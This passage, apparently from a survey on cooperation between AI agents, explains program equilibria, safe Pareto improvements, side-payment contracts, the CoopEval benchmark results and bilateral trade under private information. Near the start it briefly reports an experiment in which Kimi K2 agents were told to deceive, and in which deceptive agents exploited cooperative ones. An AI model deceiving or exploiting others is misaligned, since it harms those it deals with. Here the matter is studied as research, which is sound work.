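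Language models can write programs for such games and predict what programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time.

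They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds, and then the agents could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When the researchers simulated evolution from the average payoffs, populations of only cooperative agents and of only deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the payoff-maximising agents always took over.

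This is good evidence that models can analyse strategic code, but weaker evidence that reading code made them cooperate. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that respond to the opponent's past actions, which also work in ordinary repeated games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the models may have been trained on such strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests a looser form of program equilibrium, in which language models act as approximate interpreters of one another's policies and so need no formal proofs.

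### More equilibria, more ways to fail

All these methods leave bad equilibria in place, and some create new ones. In the shared computing cluster example, agents without an agreement complete 2 jobs each, but either can hold the other to 1 by sabotaging it. By the folk theorem, patient agents could therefore be stuck in an equilibrium where they sabotage each other half the time and average 1.5 jobs each, because each expects worse sabotage if it stops. Repetition can thus sustain outcomes that are worse for everyone than the single-round equilibrium, as well as very unequal ones, including the extortion described later.

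Even when the agents consider only good outcomes, they may not agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that whether a deal is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. Suppose each agent in the game of Chicken above expects to dare while the other swerves. Each then expects 7 and will reject any deal worth less. No outcome gives both 7, so they make no deal and crash. Asking the agents about their expectations may not help, since each has a reason to claim to expect its favourite equilibrium.

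Readable code doesn't prevent such failures either, as an example from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, shows. Two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting:

| | Agent 2 picks slot 1 | Agent 2 picks slot 2 | Agent 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks slot 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1 picks slot 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
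| Agent 1 picks slot 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Suppose each user thinks the other's program will probably insist on its favourite slot unless it meets a program that never yields. Each user's best reply is then to submit a program that never yields. If both do so, their programs pick different slots and the meeting does not take place. This can happen even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because each user had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

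### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this problem called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the game that leaves both agents at least as well off as before, however they play. The agents make this change instead of agreeing on an outcome. For example, two parties who expect to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as they would have had in a war. They don't need to agree on what that chance is if they can commit to a procedure that reproduces it.

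Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which agent 2 can also concede:

| | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 dares | (−9, −9) | (5, 1) | (8, 0) |
| Agent 1 swerves | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (8, 0) |

Agent 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it will not concede. The agents now agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of acting, and commit to actions and payments that produce these payoffs:

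| | Agent 2 writes "dare" | Agent 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 writes "dare" | (−2, −2) | (5, 3) |
| Agent 1 writes "swerve" | (3, 5) | (4, 4) |

Unless both agents write "dare", agent 2 concedes and agent 1 pays it part of the 8 units. Agent 2 receives 3 if only agent 1 writes "dare", 5 if only agent 2 does, and 4 if neither does. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

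The new game replaces each original payoff v with v/2 + 2.5. This preserves the order and relative size of all payoff differences, so the agents face the same strategic choice as before. No payoff falls, and every payoff below 5 rises. If the agents write "dare" exactly when they would have dared in the original game, both can accept the new game without agreeing on who would have backed down.

The argument assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states. An agent that dares more often because a crash now means losing only 2 would violate this assumption. Two agents who would both have swerved and received 3 each could then crash and receive −2 each.

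Such improvements do not always exist. In the Chicken game with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, the agents get 12 in total if both swerve. This is the most they can produce, so neither can get more than 6 from mutual swerving unless the other gets less. A rescaling must therefore leave 6 unchanged. If it shrank the differences between payoffs, it would lower the 7, and if it stretched them, it would lower the 2 and the 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that agents can overcome this limit in almost any game that is not zero-sum if an outsider is willing to bet with them on the game's outcome.

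*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare whole games. With it, someone who designs rules for others can sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

### What renegotiation can secure

Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. In the scheduling example, each would like its own favourite slot to replace a failed meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is inefficient, each lists better outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other's program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both agents. If they don't,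 the programs follow their original plans.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use a program that secures both agents at least the lowest payoff each gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff for each agent in these outcomes is 1, so they secure (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), for instance by meeting in slot 3.

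An agent can add outcomes to the list it accepts without weakening its bargaining position if they raise the other agent's payoff no higher than the other's worst efficient outcome would. If the other already has that much, the added outcomes must not raise its payoff at all. The other agent then has no new reason to hold out for more. If the first agent also accepted outcomes that gave the other more than this, the other might remove outcomes that gave it less from its own list.

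The result restricts the agents' beliefs, though it does not require them to predict each other correctly. Each must be certain that the other's program won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these particular outcomes to its list. The argument fails if an agent punishes any sign of flexibility. An agent must also prefer a longer list when the extra length makes no difference to its expected payoff. Finally, the agents must know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's programs exactly.

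The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In Chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, each agent's worst efficient payoff is 2, so renegotiation guarantees each agent at least 2 instead of the 0 from a crash. This is still well below the 14/3 from independent mixing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome in which only one agent cooperates is efficient and gives the cooperator 0, so the guarantee adds nothing to mutual defection. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions support no higher general guarantee. When interests partly conflict, agents can always hold beliefs under which they do no better than these minimum payoffs, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

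## Side payments and enforceable contracts

Repetition, mediators and readable programs help agents reach payoffs that are already possible in their game. Side payments, which are transfers that depend on the agents' actions, can also make new payoffs possible.

### How a payment enlarges the feasible set

In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, mentioned earlier, agent 1 can help agent 2 or work for itself, and agent 2 can use the help or ignore it:

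| | Agent 2 uses help | Agent 2 ignores help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 helps | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1 works for itself | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Agent 1 earns 1 more by working for itself, whatever agent 2 does, so without payments the agents get (1, 0). The feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Every other point gives agent 1 less than 1, so none is a Pareto improvement on (1, 0). Repeating the game or delegating to a mediator can't help either, because any other outcome would give agent 1 less than it can guarantee itself.

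Now suppose agent 2 commits to paying 5 if agent 1 helps:

| | Agent 2 uses help | Agent 2 ignores help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 helps | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |
| Agent 1 works for itself | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Agent 1 now prefers to help, agent 2 uses the help, and both get 5. The point (5, 5) is well outside the triangle. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both agents at least as well off as (1, 0), so they still have to decide how to divide a gain of 9.

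This works only if the agents can transfer payoff, observe what agent 1 did and enforce the promise. Payoff can be hard to transfer. Tewolde and colleagues mention an item that would be worth less to anyone other than its owner, who is emotionally attached to it. If half of every payment in the example were lost in transfer, agent 2 would have to give up at least 2 for agent 1 to receive 1. If nine tenths were lost, agent 2 would have to give up all 10, and the deal would bring no gain.

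Poor monitoring can also push the required payment above what the help is worth. Suppose agent 2 pays whenever a monitor reports that agent 1 helped. The monitor reports help 90% of the time when agent 1 helps and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Helping lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 and raises its chance of payment by 80 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 1.25. If the monitor instead reports help 85% of the time when agent 1 doesn't help, helping raises the chance by only 5 points, and the payment must be at least 20. Agent 2 would then pay at least 18 on average for help worth 10, and would lose from the deal unless agent 1 paid it a large fee in advance.

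Finally, the promise must be binding. Once agent 1 has helped, agent 2 has its 10 and would gain 5 by refusing to pay. If agent 1 foresees this, it will work for itself. Courts, reputation or a bond held by a third party can enforce such promises, as Jackson and Wilkie note in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000).

### When each agent makes its own promises

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if agents have well-defined property rights and can bargain at no cost, they will agree on an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie examine this argument in a two-stage model. Each agent first announces what it will pay the others for each combination of actions. The announcements are simultaneous, public and binding. The agents then play the game with these payments added. Nobody has private information, and there is no limit on how much an agent can promise.

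Coase's argument holds in this model if only one agent's actions affect the other. In Coase's example, a steel mill harms a laundry. The laundry can pay the mill just enough to make it choose the efficient output, and keep the rest of the gain.

The argument can fail when both agents' actions matter. Jackson and Wilkie give the example of two agents who each decide whether to contribute to a public good:

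| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 contributes | (2, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Agent 1 does not | (4, −1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other agent 2 if it contributes. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other agent does. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each agent's payoff is 2.

However, agent 1 can do better with a different promise. Suppose it offers agent 2 a payment of 1.1 for each contribution, including its own, while agent 2's promise stays the same. The payoffs become:

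| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 contributes | (1.8, 2.2) | (−0.1, 3.1) |
| Agent 1 does not | (2.9, 0.1) | (0, 0) |

If agent 1 contributes, it now has to return more than half of agent 2's payment, so whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 does better by not contributing. Agent 2's best reply is to contribute and get 0.1 instead of 0. Agent 1's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, but the total falls from 4 to 3. The promises that would make both agents contribute are therefore not an equilibrium of the first stage.

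Jackson and Wilkie show that no other fixed promises would work in this game. They define an agent's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it were the only one able to make promises. Here the solo payoff is 3, which an agent gets by paying just over 1 for the other's contribution and not contributing itself. An agent can always cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and then add its own best offer. If the agents don't randomise over promises, each must therefore get at least its solo payoff in equilibrium. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the agents can produce only 4 in total.

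Tewolde and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie also give a version of the game in which promises can support cooperation. In that version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

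Promises can also support mutual cooperation in the dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The solo payoff is 2, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation. Each agent could promise to pay the other 1.5 if it alone defects. Both would then get 1.5 if only one defected, so each would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. Neither agent could get more than 2 by changing its promise. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, promises cannot support mutual cooperation if an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector. In the public good example, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. In the other two games, it gains 1 in both cases.

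Side payments can even disrupt an efficient equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the agents start at an equilibrium where each gets 2, and no other outcome has a higher total. But either agent could get almost 3 by committing to a different action and paying the other a little to go along with it. Once agents can make such promises, the original outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

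How sellers compete can also determine whether their promises to one another work. Two firms can use promises to sustain the monopoly price if they compete on price, but not if they choose quantities, as in the Cournot model described earlier. In that model, the two firms could earn at most 1/4 between them, but either could get 1/5 by producing 3/5 and paying the other 1/25 to produce nothing. Each would therefore need at least 1/5 to stay with an agreement, which adds up to more than the 1/4 available.

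### Three agents and third parties

With three or more agents, promises can support any combination of actions that leaves every agent at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game, because agents can commit themselves more firmly than when there are only two. Suppose agent 1 promises to pay each other agent 100 if agent 1 defects. With only one other agent, that agent could cancel the commitment by promising the 100 back. With two others, agent 1 would owe 200, so either of them would have to promise back 200 to cancel the commitment, while receiving only 100.

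Two agents can get the same result by adding a third party that takes no action in the game and only holds a bond. But Jackson and Wilkie point out that when there are at least three agents, every equilibrium of the original game survives, so promises do not rule out the inefficient ones. They also point out that if all the agents but one can coordinate their promises, they can undo the remaining agent's commitment.

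Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order of offers makes little difference to efficiency as long as each agent can respond to the others. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that in two-agent games, alternating offers lead to more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous offers.

### Contracts that require consent

To prevent agents from undoing an agreement, Jackson and Wilkie suggest a contract that forbids any further contracts between the parties. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) analyses voluntary contracts that specify binding transfers in advance. In the basic case, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

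Haupt and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without empty threats produces the highest possible total payoff if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. The result also covers games with many steps, in which earlier actions change the situation the agents face later.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 illustrates the argument. Suppose agent 1 makes the proposal. If agent 2 rejects it, both defect and get 1 each. Agent 1 can propose that agent 2 pay it 1 whatever happens, and that an agent which defects alone pay the other 2. Under this contract, the payoffs are:

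| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Agent 1 defects | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

Each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so they get (3, 1). Agent 2 would also get 1 by rejecting the contract. If it did so for that reason, agent 1 could offer 1.01 instead, and agent 2 would then do worse by rejecting.

An outcome with a total below 4 cannot be an equilibrium, because agent 1 would gain by proposing a contract that produces 4, gives agent 2 slightly more than it would get by refusing, and leaves agent 1 the rest. This argument holds only if contracts can be detailed enough to make cooperation the only stable outcome after acceptance, and if agent 2 cannot add promises of its own.

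The procedure Tewolde and colleagues used doesn't exclude wasteful equilibria in this way. Every agent proposes a contract, the agents vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. If each expects the others to reject it, none can gain by accepting alone, so universal defection remains an equilibrium.

Haupt and colleagues also show that richer sets of contracts raise welfare even when agents observe only part of the situation. Learning agents must still find good contracts, so Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to help agents explore. They tested it in single-round games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

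### Who keeps the gain

In the contract above, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1, so the proposer gets the whole gain of 2. The coco value would give each agent 2. Tossing a coin to choose the proposer also gives each agent 2 on average, but one of them still ends up with no gain.

An agent's consent shows only that it expects to do no worse than if it refused. In the computing cluster example, each agent would complete 5 jobs alone, but only 2 if both grab capacity. Sharing produces 6 jobs in total. If the agents can transfer completed jobs to each other, the proposer can keep 4 and leave the other with 2, even though both get less than they would alone. If the proposer can also commit to sabotage after a refusal, it can keep 5 and leave the other with 1. Both contracts are efficient and voluntary, but the second divides the jobs more unequally because of a threat the proposer never carries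 out.

### Testing contracts against other mechanisms

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares contracts with repetition, reputation and mediators in four social dilemmas:

| Game | What the agents choose | If all cooperate | If all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 2 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | A price from 2 to 5 | 5 each | 2 each |
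| Public Goods | Whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which grows by half and is split among three agents | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Trust | Agent 1 chooses whether to invest more with agent 2, and agent 2 whether to share the proceeds | 10 each | 4 each |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents who name the same price each get that price. Otherwise, the agent with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2. If both name 5, an agent can raise its payoff to 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning leads from 4 to 3 and then to 2. In the Trust game, only agent 2 gains by defecting against a cooperator, but agent 1 should invest only if it expects agent 2 to share.

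The researchers tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. The models chose probabilities for their actions, and a program made the random draws. In most conditions, the researchers tested every combination of models three times. The experiments produced more than 50,000 decisions in total.

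With repetition, an agent faced the same partners every round, while with reputation it got new partners each round and saw how they had acted before. A more detailed version of reputation also showed the histories of those partners' previous partners. Agents saw records from the last three rounds, and the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round. For mediators and contracts, each agent made a proposal, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

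Each of these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for contracts with a rule under which an agent that does its part collects a fixed sum from every other agent. If the sum is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator gets 2 and a lone defector gets 1, so cooperating is always better. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2.

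The table shows the average payoffs in each game, rescaled so that universal defection scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public Goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
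| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the Public Goods game. Without that game, contracts would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. The margins of error for their overall averages also overlap slightly, as do those for mediation and repetition. Repetition did best in the Trust game.

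The order changed again in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only need to coordinate on it. The models averaged 3.67 points with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with simple reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble coordinating when they could use contracts, perhaps because the contracts complicated a simple problem.

An agent can also lose out when the group average is high. With contracts in Public Goods, the agents as a group came close to full cooperation, but Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would get if everyone defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average has a very large margin of error, so this is weak evidence about Claude in particular. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes overly nice when contracts were available.

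### What selection changed

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to more successful models. They started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those with above-average payoffs. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with mediation or contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

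Selection favours cooperation under these mechanisms because models that cooperate with each other earn more than models that often fail to cooperate. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 with mediation in the original population. A model that exploits others can also lose its advantage as the models it exploits disappear. In Public Goods with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

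The simulation is encouraging for a market in which users can compare models and switch easily. But it only changed how common each model was, and the models did not learn. A score near 1 therefore means that the remaining models cooperated with one another, not that a mixed group would learn to cooperate. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because agents there kept changing partners, so no pairing of models had a fixed payoff.

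### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The mechanisms differ in how hard it is for agents to find the cooperative equilibrium. With a contract, one good proposal can be enough for the whole group to find it. In Public Goods, 94% of the models' proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. An agent facing such a contract doesn't have to predict the others' behaviour. This may explain why contracts did well there, while repetition, which requires each agent to anticipate two others, did poorly.

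Good contracts were harder to write for the Trust game. Claude's proposals could support cooperation there 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models' proposals. Mediation also required models to delegate, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do even when the winning mediator was good. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

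Reputation requires agents to interpret one another's histories. A past defection may have been selfish, or a punishment for somebody else's defection. The models often cited uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies as a reason for their choices. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. In Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, models other than Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds, so many agents soon had bad records.

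The detailed version of reputation did worse on average than the simple one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple reputation, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, although in theory a longer future should make cooperation easier to sustain. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well.

The theoretical guarantees also differed slightly across the versions the researchers tested. The main proof for reputation requires the detailed version with an unlimited history, but the agents saw only three rounds. With limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for both repetition and reputation, in which agents may rely on threats they would not want to carry out. The weaker result can't by itself explain why repetition did so much better than reputation, since it applies to both.

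### What the experiment can support

Telling the models to maximise their own points makes this a good test of whether a mechanism can produce cooperation without goodwill. We can infer less from it about agents with ordinary instructions, which may care about fairness or the people affected. The instruction probably also influenced the reasons the models gave. GPT-5.2 classified their written reasoning and found that self-interest and the search for an equilibrium were the most common reasons.

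The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and none had special training or software for negotiation. Three runs per combination are too few to conclude much about a particular pair of models in a particular game, so the averages across games and opponents are more reliable.

The experiment also met all the conditions that contracts need. Points were transferable, and a program observed every action and enforced each accepted contract at no cost. A contract could also cover every possible outcome of these small games. This may partly explain why contracts had clearer benefits here than in CT-Bench, where they often covered only some of the moves the players needed. The agents in CoopEval also knew one another's exact payoffs, so they could tell which contracts would benefit everyone.

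## Private information

Agents that trade for different users usually don't know one another's payoffs. Only the buyer's agent knows the most its user would pay, and only the seller's agent knows the least its user would accept. Each can gain by misstating its figure, but doing so can prevent deals that would have benefited both sides.

### Honest reports

Payments sometimes remove the reason to lie. In the earlier example, two users want the same slot, which is worth 4 to an urgent user and 1 to one who can wait, and each user is equally likely to be either kind. Without payments, their agents could achieve only 2.5 on average, out of a possible 3.25.

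Now suppose that if only one agent reports urgency, it gets the slot and pays the other agent 1. If the reports match, a coin toss decides and nobody pays. An urgent user expects 2.5 if its agent is honest and 1.5 if it lies. A user who can wait expects 0.75 if its agent is honest and 0.25 if it lies. Both agents therefore report honestly, and the average rises to 3.25.

A rule is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully when it expects the others to do so. Agents can also bargain without reporting anything, for instance by making offers, bluffing or walking out. By the revelation principle, every outcome they can reach this way is also the outcome of some incentive-compatible rule.

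Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a trusted program can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game without giving agents a reason to lie to it. The program asks each agent for its private information, works out what an agent with that information would have done in the game, and carries out the result. If an agent gained by lying to the program, it would also have gained in the original game by acting as if its information were different, so its original behaviour would not have been part of an equilibrium.

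The incentive-feasible set therefore contains every outcome that agents with private information can achieve in equilibrium, however they bargain. When participation is voluntary, the set includes only outcomes that each agent expects to be at least as good as staying out.

Whether a rule in this set counts as efficient depends on whether the agents judge it before they learn their own information, after they learn their own but not the others', or once everything is known. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, covering each of these three stages with and without taking incentives into account. They also give an example in which all the agents might reject a rule that is efficient given their incentives, because the agents can infer something about what another agent knows from its wish to change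 the rule.

### One buyer and one seller

Payments are not always enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns one item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw. They prove that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these requirements:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- The agents' behaviour is an equilibrium.
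- Each agent, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent, that the agents are risk neutral, and that each valuation can fall anywhere in an interval. The two intervals must overlap, because if the seller's cost were never above 50 and the buyer's value never below 50, the two could always trade at a fixed price of 50.

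The assumption about intervals matters too. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trade is then beneficial only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. At a price of 2, the buyer and seller are both willing to trade in exactly that case, so trading at that price whenever both are willing is fully efficient.

In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With full information, the agents would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost, which happens half the time. The average gain from these trades is 1/3, so the expected gain, counting the cases with no trade, is 1/6.

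To see why the agents cannot achieve this, suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 pretends that it is 0.7. If trade is efficient, the buyer gets the item with probability 0.7, on the terms meant for a buyer with a value of 0.7. The item is worth 0.1 more to this buyer, so its expected gain from lying is 0.07 higher than the expected gain of a buyer whose value really is 0.7. To remove the incentive to lie, honesty must give the buyer at least as much. Adding up such differences in very small steps from 0 to b shows that a buyer with value b must have an expected gain of at least b²/2.

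That equals the expected gain from all of this buyer's efficient trades. The average over all buyers is 1/6, the whole expected gain from trade. By the same argument, the seller must also expect 1/6 on average. Keeping both honest therefore requires 1/3 in total, but trade produces only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best the agents can do is to trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Since the density of a gap of size d is 1 − d, the expected gain is

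∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

This is about 84% of the full 1/6. The agents give up 44% of the beneficial trades, but these have the smallest gains.

A simple game achieves this result. Both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

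Two cruder procedures, a fixed price of 1/2 and a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from either agent, each yield 1/8 here, or 75% of the full-information gain. The share can be lower under other distributions. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) shows that the best voluntary procedure without a subsidy always secures at least half of the full-information gain. Choosing at random who makes the offer does not guarantee half, and *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites cases where it yields less.

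### Paying for honesty

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism restores full efficiency by giving each agent a payoff that moves one for one with the total gain. With one buyer and one seller, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. An agent's report then affects whether they trade but not the price that agent faces, so each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports. A buyer that overstates its value risks paying more than the item is worth to it, and a buyer that understates its value risks missing a good deal.

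If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so somebody else must add 0.2. The deficit always equals the gain from the trade and averages 1/6, the smallest subsidy that could make trade fully efficient. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proves that for a broad class of preferences, only payments of this form can make honesty the best choice in this strong sense.

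If the agents already know their valuations, they cannot cover the deficit with an entry fee, because a buyer with a valuation near 0 almost never trades and would refuse to pay. But before learning its valuation, each agent expects to gain 1/6 from the mechanism and would pay a fee of 1/12. The two fees cover the average deficit and leave each agent with an expected gain of 1/12. Two agents that expect to trade could therefore do better by agreeing on a procedure before they know what they will trade, provided neither can back out later.

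*Efficient Bilateral Trade* surveys earlier results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. With many competing traders, a single agent has little influence on the price and so gains little by misstating its valuation.

### Disclosure between agents

The theorem assumes that agents cannot prove what they know. Software agents might be able to, for instance by letting another program inspect their instructions. This ability alone can be enough to bring out nearly all private information. A buyer with a low value wants to prove it to get a low price, so a seller will suspect that a silent buyer has a high value. Buyers with slightly higher values then also prefer to disclose, and so on up the range of values.

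This process can fail when disclosure is costly or exposes the agent to harm. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak, and a war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A strong country 2 would accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, and a weak one would accept 0.1. If both types are equally likely, country 1 expects 0.5 from offering 0.1 and gets 0.3 from offering 0.7, so it makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

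Country 2 refuses to let inspectors verify its strength because they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 2 could disclose its strength on the condition that country 1 had committed not to attack the weak point, the two could split the territory 0.8 to 0.2. Each would then get 0.1 more than from a war in which country 2 is strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton formalise this with readable programs like those described earlier. Each program decides what to do, and to whom to disclose its agent's information, based on the other programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what the others could hold it to without revealing their own information to it. The payoffs need not be incentive compatible, because an agent that has to prove its information cannot lie about it. In the trading example,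 the programs could disclose both valuations to each other and split every gain equally, achieving the full expected gain of 1/6. An agent whose program refused these terms would learn nothing about the other's valuation and get no trade.

The assumptions are strong. Agents must be able to verify disclosures, make binding conditional commitments, agree on how likely each kind of agent is, and observe a shared random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. Programs written by different developers might also fail to recognise each other's commitments.

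An agent that shows its code to prove its good faith also risks revealing private information contained in that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information separate from the code, or placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment. The copies would inspect each other and report only what the programs had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

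Even perfect inspection of an agent might not reveal what its user wants. A buyer who would pay 100 could tell their agent that the limit is 70, and the agent could honestly prove that its limit is 70. Unless something outside the agent verifies the user's valuation, inspection shifts the incentive to lie from the agent to the user.

### How agents bargain in practice

Experiments with language models mostly use ordinary bargaining, without verified disclosure. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models. The seller posted a price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to agree. Each had a secret price limit, and in a third of the cases no price could satisfy both.

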